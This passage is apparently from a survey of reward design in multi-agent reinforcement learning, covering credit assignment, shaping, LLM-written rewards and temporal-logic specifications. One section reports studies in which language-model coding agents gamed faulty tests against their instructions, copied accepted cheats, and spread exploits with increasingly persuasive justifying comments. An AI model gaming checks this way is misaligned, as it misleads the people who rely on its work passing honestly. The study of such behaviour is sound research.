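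### Misplaced credit and idle agents

Because a team reward is noisy, an agent can get credit for something a teammate did, or receive a high reward while doing nothing. In Maisonhaute and colleagues' example of the first problem, an agent walks away from a resource just as its partner collects one.

Long tasks make misplaced credit worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) discusses teams of language models in which one model, the orchestrator, assigns work to the others. Runs of one such system, Kimi's Agent Swarm, can involve up to 1,500 coordinated steps. If every message receives an equal share of credit for the final result, the message that decided the outcome gets no more credit than a routine one.

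The medic that waits at e in the wildfire task is idle in this way because the team reward credits it for fires that the firefighter put out. A difference reward would give it nothing for waiting and 20 for completing both rescues, so its reward would reflect its own contribution. But a single violation would still bring a penalty of 100. The difference reward assigns credit within the group objective and keeps any error in that objective, including badly chosen reward or penalty amounts.

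Agents may also gain by being idle if they share the benefits of work but are penalised individually for doing it. Suppose one agent incurs a penalty of 2 for working, and its work adds 3 to the output of a three-member team, which divides the output equally. The agent gets back only 1 of the 3, so it does better by doing nothing, although its work would leave the team better off by 1. If all three reason this way, nobody works. Economists call this free riding. Free riding cannot be an equilibrium under a pure team reward that subtracts everyone's penalties, because each agent would then gain 1 by working. The designer can create the problem unintentionally by adding a penalty for each agent's own energy use to a shared reward.

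*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents 20 test environments, including a team-production game with a free-riding equilibrium. The environments separate a game's payoffs from the rewards the agents train on, so researchers can keep the payoffs fixed and train the agents on private, partly shared or fully cooperative rewards. Any change in behaviour then comes from the designer's choice of reward.

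### Social dilemmas

Free riding is an example of a social dilemma, a situation in which behaviour that benefits each individual makes the group worse off. Researchers in multi-agent learning study such dilemmas in games that last many steps. Pant and Yu trace this work from Gathering and Wolfpack, which extend the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, to Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, agents must maintain a public good, and in Harvest, they can exhaust a shared resource.

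*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) uses Harvest, also known as the Commons Game. Five agents collect apples on a grid, and each sees only the area around it. Apples grow back faster where more remain. An agent receives 1 for each apple it eats and 0 otherwise. It can also tag another agent, which removes that agent from the map for a while but earns no direct reward.

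This reward looks reasonable as a description of one agent's job. Suppose an agent reaches the last apple in a patch, and leaving it would let the patch produce three apples later. Eating the apple gives the agent a reward of 1 immediately. If it waits, it can expect only three-fifths of an apple, because five agents will compete for the three. So it eats the apple, and the group gets one apple instead of three.

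Caftory and colleagues measured four features of the group's behaviour:

- **Efficiency:** the total reward collected per step.
- **Equality:** how evenly the agents share the reward.
- **Sustainability:** how late in the run, on average, agents are still collecting apples.
- **Peace:** the share of time that agents spend free of tagging.

When agents learned from the game's own reward with PPO, a widely used algorithm that updates the policy from its latest experience, they harvested too aggressively and depleted the apples. Longer training or different settings did not help them recover. Agents trained with DQN, an older algorithm that learns from stored experience, also depleted the apples for a time but eventually learned to harvest more sustainably, as Perolat and colleagues had found in 2017. This took many more training steps.

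The individual reward gives agents a reason to be greedy, but the algorithm also influences whether they recover, since DQN agents did so under the same reward. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once PPO agents turn greedy, their new experience contains little except depleted orchards, so they have no chance to learn the value of restraint.

Their remedy replaces the individual reward with a learned one. After each run, the training program scores the whole group on a chosen measure, such as efficiency. It then compares pairs of runs and trains a neural network to predict rewards that add up to more in the better run. If $s_x$ is the sum of predicted rewards in run $x$, the network's probability that $x$ is better than $y$ is

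$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

All agents share this network, but each receives a prediction based only on its own observation and action. This turns a judgement about the group into a reward that each agent can connect with its own behaviour.

Agents trained this way avoided the depletion that the PPO agents got stuck in. In one version of the method, which combined all the agents' experience when comparing runs, the network learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with other apples nearby, a distinction nobody had programmed. A second version, which compared agents' individual experiences, showed no clear difference of this kind, although its agents also cooperated.

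The choice of group measure still mattered. When Caftory and colleagues optimised only efficiency with the second version, equality steadily declined. Optimising the product of efficiency and equality kept equality high without reducing efficiency, though the agents over-harvested even more at first. Forgetting to include equality would be the same kind of omission as leaving a term out of an ordinary reward.

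These results come from a single game with similar agents, and a program scored every run exactly, which human judges could not do. Caftory and colleagues do not claim that the network divides credit correctly among actions. The main comparison is with agents given individual rewards, so the experiment does not show whether a plain team reward would have worked as well.

### Hints that leave the equilibria unchanged

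Designers often add intermediate rewards, called shaping rewards, because the main reward arrives too rarely to learn from. These additions can introduce new exploits. The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover and then damaged them again were exploiting a shaping reward.

Potential-based shaping removes this kind of loop. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. When the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

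$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Progress earns a bonus, and losing that progress brings an equal penalty, apart from discounting. If the StarCraft designers had used the damage the enemies had not yet recovered from as the potential, the agents would have lost points whenever the shields recovered, so the cycle would have gained them nothing.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that such shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged, however many agents receive it. Over a run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

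$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot affect it, so shaping shifts the return of all its policies equally. An agent that could not gain by changing its policy before shaping therefore cannot gain by changing it afterwards. In tasks that end, the final potential must also be the same however the task finishes, and it is usually set to zero.

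For a single agent, potential-based shaping can speed up or slow down learning without changing which policy is best. With several agents, it can also change the result, because a game may have several equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko show that, for common learning algorithms, this shaping has the same effect as giving an agent different initial estimates of how good each state is. The agent then explores differently, which changes what every other agent experiences, so the group may settle on a different equilibrium.

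Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small game. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe reward of 9 or to a state in which both agents must choose between actions $a$ and $b$. Both agents receive 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. The equilibria are the safe option and the two ways of matching. They trained pairs of agents with no shaping, with potentials that encouraged matching, with potentials that encouraged mismatching, and with a bonus for mismatching that was not potential-based.

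| Shaping | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Matching 72% of the time, otherwise the safe option |
| Potentials that favour matching | Matching 100% of the time |
| Potentials that favour mismatching | The safe option |
| Bonus for mismatching, not potential-based | Mismatching |

The misleading potentials steered the agents away from the best equilibrium, but never made mismatching an equilibrium. The ordinary bonus changed the game itself, so the agents learned to choose the outcome that originally carried a penalty of 10.

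Without shaping, some learners favour the safe option because matching is risky while their partner is still experimenting. Garrido-Merchán describes a general tendency of this kind, in which noisy independent learners favour the equilibrium that is safer against an unpredictable partner over the one that gives every agent more reward.

Designers still rely on the guarantee. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a reward given only when every agent has finished its task. It then uses completion of each agent's own task as a potential, so agents receive feedback on their own part without waiting for the whole team.

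Potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. If each robot receives the value of its own site, all three go to A, and this shaping cannot change that equilibrium. Shaping helps when the rewards already make the intended behaviour an equilibrium but the agents have trouble finding it. If the intended behaviour is not an equilibrium, the designer has to change the underlying rewards, for example by using the difference reward.

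### Five ways that agents can undermine one another

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) describes agents that each optimise a metric that only approximates their goal, using a simplified picture of the world and of the other agents. He lists five ways in which other agents' actions can then make an agent's behaviour harmful to its own goal.

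| Failure mode | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system into a condition that none of them anticipated | Fishing fleets in separate regions jointly cause the fish population to collapse |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in one another's way | Research groups spend so much effort competing for funds that less research gets done |
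| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits gaps in another's model of the system | A trader makes trades that lure others into buying or selling, then profits from the price change |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | A seller posts fake reviews to mislead a rating system |
| Goal co-option | One agent takes control of a system that another relies on | An attacker changes the labels on another system's training data |

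Accidental steering and coordination failure can happen without a hostile agent. In one of Manheim's toy models, several agents share a goal and each controls one quantity. The goal improves as the total rises to a threshold, then turns negative beyond it. With ten agents and a threshold of 70, the goal is 70 when each agent sets its quantity to 7. If every agent raises its quantity to 8, each agent's own metric improves, but the goal falls to −80. Manheim also cites two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

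In the other failure modes, one agent takes advantage of another. This can happen even if the victim's reward worked well in testing, because the tests may not have included an opponent trying to exploit it. Competition can similarly expose faults in the environment, as it did in hide-and-seek. Manheim supports his list with toy models and examples, mostly from finance and other human institutions, so he does not estimate how common each failure is among learning agents.

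### How exploits arise and spread in a team

Agents that share their work can also pass exploits to one another. The best recent evidence comes from two 2026 studies of language models that write code. These studies can show whether one agent's exploit changes what others do, and whether tests of individual agents reliably predict how a team behaves. They provide little evidence about how multi-agent training would unfold, because the agents did not learn together from a hand-written reward.

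In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. All the agents were released models whose weights stayed fixed during the experiments.

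Seven per cent of agents working alone broke the rule. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent broke the rule.

A further experiment traced the gap to one sentence in the teams' instructions, saying that a submission would be accepted if it passed the tests agents could see. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. When team agents saw an empty record without the sentence, 4 out of 68 did. Being in a team therefore did not produce the first cheats. The sentence described what the automatic check would accept, and many agents followed the check instead of the rule. A designer can thus cause reward hacking by describing the proxy too prominently, even while forbidding the exploit.

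Teammates began to influence agents' behaviour once cheats entered the record. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent broke the rule, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Labelling the cheat as rejected still left the method visible, and it reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated.

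Team size therefore matters even if each member is fairly reliable. If every agent had an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, a team of 16 would have a 69 per cent chance of containing at least one cheat, and the others could then copy it. Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them.

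The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted. Within one conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem, but the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small coding models with an automatic evaluator that a program could pass without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit this flaw. The researchers then took passing programs that these models had written for other tasks and gave them to 14 different models that had not taken part in the training.

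Some much stronger models copied the exploit. After seeing ten programs from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 85 per cent of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 per cent. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1 per cent, but when its first attempt failed and it received feedback from the evaluator, it used a hack in about a quarter of cases. Several weaker models rarely copied the exploit, possibly because they could not make it work. The trained models also passed on the strategy when they wrote only a plan and another model wrote the code.

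Hu and colleagues derived a condition for an exploit to spread along a chain of agents, each of which sees $k$ passing programs from the agent before it. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that an agent produces a hack after seeing exactly one hacked program, and $u_0$ its chance of solving the task when it sees none. When hacks are rare, the fraction of hacked programs grows or shrinks at each step by a factor of about

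$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

With $k = 5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.1$, agents that solve 40 per cent of tasks have $\mathcal{R} = 1.25$, so hacks become more common. Agents that solve 80 per cent have $\mathcal{R} = 0.625$, and hacks die out because honest solutions displace them. The model assumes that agents respond to hacked examples in the same way throughout. In some experimental chains on hard tasks, the comments justifying the hacked code became more persuasive as the code passed from agent to agent.

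Exploits can affect a team even when no other agent copies them. Hu and colleagues asked orchestrator models to assign tasks based on each coder's previous work and pass record. Several assigned more tasks to the hacking coder than to an otherwise identical honest one. Independent code reviewers blocked most of the hacks, but most reviewers were more likely to accept a hack when shown that the program had passed the evaluator. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

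## Can a flawed reward be repaired by adjusting it?

Designers usually arrive at a reward by trial and error. They write one, train agents on it, watch the result, change the numbers or add a term, and train again. This can remove a visible fault, such as a bonus that agents collect in a loop. But designers often judge each new reward on a few training runs in one setting, and may miss faults that don't appear in those runs.

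### Trial and error by experts

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They studied the practice using a small single-agent task called Hungry Thirsty, in which the agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The true reward is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

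Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with the same learning algorithm under different settings, and ranked them by the true reward their agents earned. The rankings hardly agreed. Those at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward kept the agent fed for more than seven times as many steps at 0.8 as at 0.99. A designer who tunes a reward with one learning set-up may therefore fit it to that set-up, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

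Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning also had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. They tried about four rewards each. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards made the intended behaviour optimal, but only 14 did when the corners were opposite. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked with neighbouring corners, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

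A common cause of the invalid rewards was scoring each state by how good it seemed, which 83 per cent of participants did. One participant gave −1 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and 1 when it was neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and keep drinking, even though the order of the scores looks sensible.

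A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The agent eats for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, walks nine steps back at −1 each, drinks, and walks nine steps out again at 0.3 each. This cycle earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while drinking earns 0.3 on every step. If the food is only three steps away, the cycle earns about 0.49 per step, more than drinking does.

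Better feedback during tuning can help. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. All 11 saw pairs of video clips with an expert's preference marked, and the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw a score for how well their weights matched the expert's preferences. For example, weights that matched the expert's preference on 12 of 15 pairs and contradicted it on 3 would score (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

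Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of trials when participants had the score and 20 per cent when they did not. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Adjusting the rewards was still laborious. Participants changed their weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

### Two weightings of the wildfire reward

Hsu and colleagues tried the obvious repair to the wildfire reward, swapping the +50 for a fire and the +10 for a rescue. They kept both penalties at −100 and trained agents with PPO for 5,000 episodes on the 3 by 3 grid and on a larger 5 by 5 grid. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with standard errors.

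| Grid | Reward | Distance between agents | Steps to put out all fires | Steps to rescue all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | Fire +50, rescue +10 | 2.8 ± 0.01 | 77.13 ± 5.7 | Not within 1,000 |
| 3 by 3 | Fire +10, rescue +50 | 2.5 ± 0.01 | 33.43 ± 4.1 | 787.03 ± 31.8 |
| 5 by 5 | Fire +50, rescue +10 | 5.6 ± 0.02 | 31.2 ± 4.5 | 7,057.8 ± 1,047.9 |
| 5 by 5 | Fire +10, rescue +50 | 4.2 ± 0.01 | 62.7 ± 9.7 | Not within 10,000 |

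On the small grid the swap improved every measure, including firefighting, although each fire now earned a fifth as much. On the larger grid it doubled the time to put out the fires, and the agents no longer completed the rescues before the time limit. Only the distance between the agents improved on both grids. The average distance was still above two cells in every case, so under each reward the agents were sometimes out of range despite the penalty.

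These figures reflect poor learning as well as poor weights. On the small grid, one plan completes the whole task in six steps without a violation, and both rewards score it well. The agents took hundreds of steps because they had not found a similar plan. Weights affect what agents discover during training as well as which behaviour scores highest, so a designer cannot predict the agents' eventual priorities from the weights alone.

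The same weights also have different effects on different maps. Two agents placed on random cells are more than two cells apart 25 per cent of the time on the 3 by 3 grid and 63 per cent of the time on the 5 by 5 grid. If the penalty applies at every step, an untrained pair loses about 25 points per step to it on the small grid and 63 on the large one, while a fire or a rescue earns the same on both. This is a reason to expect weights to need retuning, but it does not explain why the order reversed, and neither do Hsu and colleagues. They tried only two weightings, so better ones may exist.

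A similar problem arose in a puzzle where an agent lines up dominoes so that the letters along the top match those along the bottom. With five kinds of domino, the best of four hand-written rewards gave +5 for matching letters and −2 otherwise. With six kinds, that reward produced no solutions, and the only one of the four that produced any gave +1 and −1.

### Turning a list of requirements into penalties

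*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2021) starts from a written specification. In its simulated factory, up to eight agents carry items around a 5 by 5 grid of machines. Each item needs four processing tasks, partly in a fixed order, before it can leave. The functional requirement is to finish every item quickly. The non-functional requirements are to use only the machines an item needs, keep to the marked paths, avoid collisions and stop while an emergency signal is on.

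Ritz and colleagues gave each requirement its own term and compared several combinations. The three most informative were:

| Event | Basic reward | Full reward | Staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task finished | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Each step | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Operating a machine | 0 | −0.2 | 0, later −0.2 |
| Leaving the paths | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Collision | 0 | −0.4 | 0, later −0.4 |
| Ignoring an emergency signal | 0 | −1 | 0, later −1 |

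The full reward reduced violations with both four and eight agents, but it slowed the work only with eight. The staged reward, which added some penalties partway through training, kept violations nearly as low. Agents that learned independently with DQN also finished much sooner with the staged reward than with the full one, but the gain was slight for VDN, which trains agents on a shared team reward.

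The emergency signal created a conflict because agents could finish sooner by ignoring it. Six DQN agents trained on the full reward obeyed the signal but failed to finish within the 50-step limit. Under the staged reward, they finished in reasonable time with few violations of any kind.

The staged reward ends with the same values as the full one, so those values allow the intended behaviour. The full reward failed because agents that faced every penalty from the start did not learn to do the work. Adjusting the reward over time fixed this, but the designer then also had to choose when to introduce each penalty. Ritz and colleagues expected translating a specification into a reward to become much harder for self-interested agents with partly opposing goals.

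### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this work. *The End of Reward Engineering* describes an early system, Eureka, which gave GPT-4 an environment's source code and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote a reward function as a program and revised it using feedback from training. The resulting reward functions matched or exceeded experts' designs.

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, argue that summary statistics from training can show that a reward is failing but not why. The cause may be a bonus for a useless action, or credit that goes to only one of the agents who earned it. Their main example is a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which one agent, the supplier, has to pass ingredients across a counter to the other, the cook. Only a soup with three onions earns the task reward of 20.

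The game's built-in shaping rewards also give the acting agent 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for fetching a useful dish and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, whatever it contains. Agents trained with these rewards delivered 407 soups in 150 test games. None was valid, and 386 contained a single onion.

The repair method works as follows:

1. The researchers write a diagnostic program for the task. In Overcooked, it replays recorded moments twice, once with an agent acting and once with both agents staying still, and compares the rewards. If starting or collecting a worthless soup earns more than staying still, the reward has a fault.
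2. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reads the diagnostic results and training records, revises the reward program and can test its changes in short training runs.
3. Each of two revised programs then goes through a full training run. The program with the highest task return, which counts only valid deliveries, becomes the starting point for a second round.
4. The researchers retrain the best program with a second random seed, a number that fixes the chance events in a run. They keep it only if its average over both seeds beats that of the original reward.
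5. They freeze the program and train new agents on five unused seeds.

Removing the bonus for worthless soups was not enough to repair the reward. When the model penalised invalid soups, the agents stopped delivering them but delivered no valid ones either. The task return reached 110.7 once the model also split the credit for useful ingredients between the agents and added a small penalty for fetching a dish too early. It reached 128.7 when the supplier received credit for valid soups that the cook collected.

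Urgun and Gungor also tested a second kitchen layout and a foraging task in which two agents must work together to collect each item of food. The table shows average task returns on the new seeds.

| Training reward | Divided kitchen | Separate kitchens | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-written shaping | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
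| Language model without the diagnostic | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with the diagnostic | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The diagnostic came out ahead in all three tasks, but the margins are uncertain. In the divided kitchen, the 95 per cent interval for its gain over hand-written shaping runs from −8.8 to 50.3. With twice as much training, its lead over the Eureka-style search fell from 22.1 points to 4.9. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, and a person had to write a new diagnostic for each type of task.

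Their clearest result came from changing which agent gets the credit. The selected reward for the divided kitchen gave 6 points for placing an ingredient, 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. When all 6 went to the cook, the team's total for each placement stayed the same, but the average task return fell from about 68 to 0.4 because the supplier stopped passing ingredients. Performance with the hand-written shaping collapsed in the same way when only the acting agent received it. A designer who watched only the team's total reward could not have found this fault by changing the size of the bonuses.

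### One reward for a family of tasks

The wildfire weights failed to carry over to a larger map. Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, tested whether a language model could write a reward that does. He used two families of tasks, one set in Overcooked kitchens and the other in SMAX, a version of StarCraft combat. For each family, the model worked with three development scenarios while two others stayed hidden.

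The model could read source code, examine recordings of play and write its own programs to analyse them. It produced six candidate rewards over three generations, with up to two full-length trial runs for each. In one trial, agents trained with a draft reward won 22 of 256 battles. The model examined the agents' missed chances to fire, removed the penalties for individual deaths and revised several other terms. Agents trained with the new draft won 238 battles.

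A fixed formula chose the winner in each family:

$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3} \frac{J_m(R) - B_m}{\max(|B_m|,\, 1)}$$

Here $J_m(R)$ is the task return in development scenario $m$ after training on reward $R$, and $B_m$ is the return after training on the game's default reward. Raising a return from 200 to 250 counts as a gain of 0.25, while raising a win rate from 0.5 to 0.9 counts as a gain of 0.4 because the divisor is never less than 1.

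Urgun then froze the winning programs and trained new agents from scratch in the hidden scenarios, with ten seeds each. In the two kitchens, task returns were 58.2 and 52.5 per cent higher than with the default reward. The win rate rose from 27.3 to 96.1 per cent for ten marines facing eleven, and from 74.6 to 83.6 per cent in battles between random teams of ten. The average win rate across the two combat scenarios was 89.9 per cent, compared with 84.2 for a search that used fixed diagnostic reports and 79.2 for one modelled on Eureka. GARDEN made 155 calls to the language model, while each of the other searches made 18.

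This is much better evidence of transfer than the wildfire experiment, perhaps because a program can work out routes and shortages from the current state instead of attaching fixed points to events. But Urgun ran only one search per method and had already examined one of the hidden combat scenarios in pilot tests. He also kept the default shaping rewards constant throughout training, whereas the usual Overcooked set-up phases them out, so the Overcooked gains may be partly due to a weaker baseline.

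### What decides which reward wins?

Both methods follow Booth and colleagues' advice to define the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the agent learn. The language model rewrites the training reward, but it cannot change the task return used to choose between candidate rewards. A reward that encourages worthless soups is not chosen, however much of it the agents collect, because the task return counts only valid deliveries. Where the task return is reliable, search over rewards has a good chance of working.

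However, the task return can itself be a proxy. In Overcooked, a team that makes an invalid delivery earns nothing for it but loses only time. In the last round of repairs to the divided kitchen, the winning reward led to a return of 128.7 with 0.27 invalid soups per game, while the runner-up led to 111.3 with 0.07. A restaurant might well prefer the runner-up because it produced fewer invalid soups. In SMAX, a team wins if it kills every enemy and at least one of its own units survives, so losing nine units out of ten counts the same as losing none. The StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds and let the built-in AI fight for them would also have done well if judged only on victories.

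GARDEN's formula makes a further judgement by averaging scores over scenarios. A reward that scores 0.6, 0.6 and −0.3 averages 0.3, so it ranks above one that scores 0.25 in all three. A designer who needs a reward to be safe everywhere would choose the second. Picking the best of several noisy results also tends to overstate how well the selected reward performs. The reward selected for the divided kitchen scored 128.7 on the seed used to compare candidates but averaged 87.2 on the new seeds.

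If nobody can write down a measure of success, a person or a model can judge the behaviour instead. In CARD, another system that *The End of Reward Engineering* describes, the language model itself judges whether behaviour matches the objective, so if it misunderstands the task, the reward can contain the same error.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, designed a method that relies on human preferences. It keeps the flawed reward and learns a correction:

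$$\hat{r}_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = \hat{r}_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

A judge compares runs by agents trained on the current reward with runs by a reference policy, which need not perform well. The correction $g$ stays close to zero where the original reward ranks the runs correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks that Pan and colleagues used, and on a small gridworld. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried, usually with fewer comparisons.

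But they simulated the judge with the true reward, so the experiment shows that repair works when judgements reflect the intent with some random error, not whether real judges would notice a subtle exploit. In the glucose task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made results worse. What counts as a flaw in this task also depends on which measure is treated as the true goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treated the patient's health as the true goal and a focus on cost as the flaw, while Pan and colleagues did the reverse.

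A designer cannot use total points to choose the best weights for the wildfire task, because the total depends on those weights. The designer could instead pass a run only if it meets every requirement of the task, which avoids having to decide how to weigh fires against victims. Untrained agents would almost never pass this test, so it would give a search little information at first, and the designer would still need to turn it into a signal that agents can learn from.

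## How does a temporal logic formula become a learning objective?

A test that passes or fails a whole run needs an exact definition of a pass. Designers often write this definition as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Software converts the formula into a state machine that checks each run, and the agents learn to pass the check as often as they can.

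### Labels, traces and temporal operators

LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are simple facts about a state, such as "the medic is in cell f". A labelling function gives each state a label, the set of propositions that are true there. As the agents move from state to state, the labels form a trace. A formula can refer only to facts expressed by one of these propositions.

Formulas join propositions with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "if ... then" ($\rightarrow$), and add four temporal operators:

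| Operator | Name | When it is true at a given step |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ | Next | $\varphi$ is true at the following step |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ | Eventually | $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step |
| $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ | Always | $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | Until | $\psi$ is true now or later, and $\varphi$ is true at every step before that |

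"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other two. "Eventually $\varphi$" is short for "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" means that "not $\varphi$" never happens:

$$\mathsf{F}\,\varphi \equiv \text{true}\;\mathsf{U}\,\varphi \qquad\qquad \mathsf{G}\,\varphi \equiv \neg\mathsf{F}\,\neg\varphi$$

"Until" is stricter in LTL than in everyday English. Someone who agrees to "wait here until I call" has kept the agreement even if the call never comes. In LTL, $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ is false if $\psi$ never happens.

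Alechina and Logan give examples of how the operators combine. The formula $\mathsf{G}((\neg\text{passport} \vee \neg\text{ticket}) \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\neg\text{board})$ means that a traveller who lacks a passport or a ticket at one step does not board at the next. Nesting operators can express order. In a task based on Minecraft, $\mathsf{F}(\text{wood} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{factory})$ means that the agent eventually collects wood and uses the factory at that step or later.

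Standard LTL describes infinite traces, but most training runs end. The finite-trace version keeps the same operators but evaluates them only up to the last step. "Eventually" then means "before the run ends", and "next" is always false at the last step because no step follows it.

Some requirements that differ on infinite traces become equivalent on finite ones. On an infinite trace, $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{base}$ means that an agent returns to base again and again, and $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\text{base}$ means that it eventually stays there forever. On a finite trace, both are true exactly when the agent is at base on the last step. A designer who wants a robot to patrol indefinitely therefore needs infinite traces, but finite traces are enough for the wildfire task because it can be finished.

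### The wildfire requirements as formulas

Hsu and colleagues translate the wildfire task one requirement at a time. They give each agent its own trace so that they can express how one agent's path should depend on the other's. If each label instead contains both agents' positions, the same requirements can be written in ordinary LTL. Let $\mathit{ff}_c$ mean that the firefighter is in cell c, $\mathit{med}_g$ that the medic is in cell g, and so on, and let *near* mean that the agents are at most two cells apart.

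| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The firefighter puts out all three fires | $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{ff}_c \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{ff}_f \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{ff}_i$ |
| The medic rescues both victims | $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{med}_g \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{med}_f$ |
| The agents stay in range | $\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{near}$ |
| The medic stays out of each burning cell until the fire is out | $(\neg\mathit{med}_c\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{ff}_c) \wedge (\neg\mathit{med}_f\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{ff}_f) \wedge (\neg\mathit{med}_i\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{ff}_i)$ |

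These formulas treat a visit by the firefighter as putting out the fire, and a visit by the medic as a rescue. Joining the four lines with "and" gives one formula for the whole task. The first line is redundant, because each "until" in the last line already requires the firefighter to reach the cell. In everyday use, "until" also covers the case where the fire is never put out and the medic stays out. A designer who wanted that meaning would write $(\neg\mathit{med}_f\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{ff}_f) \vee \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{med}_f$.

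The six-step plan with earlier rescues satisfies the formula, but the plan that left the medic waiting at e does not, because the medic never reaches g or f.

### What formulas offer a designer

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) separates stating a task from helping an agent learn it, as Booth and colleagues do. The designer states the task as a formula, and so can change the guidance without redefining the task.

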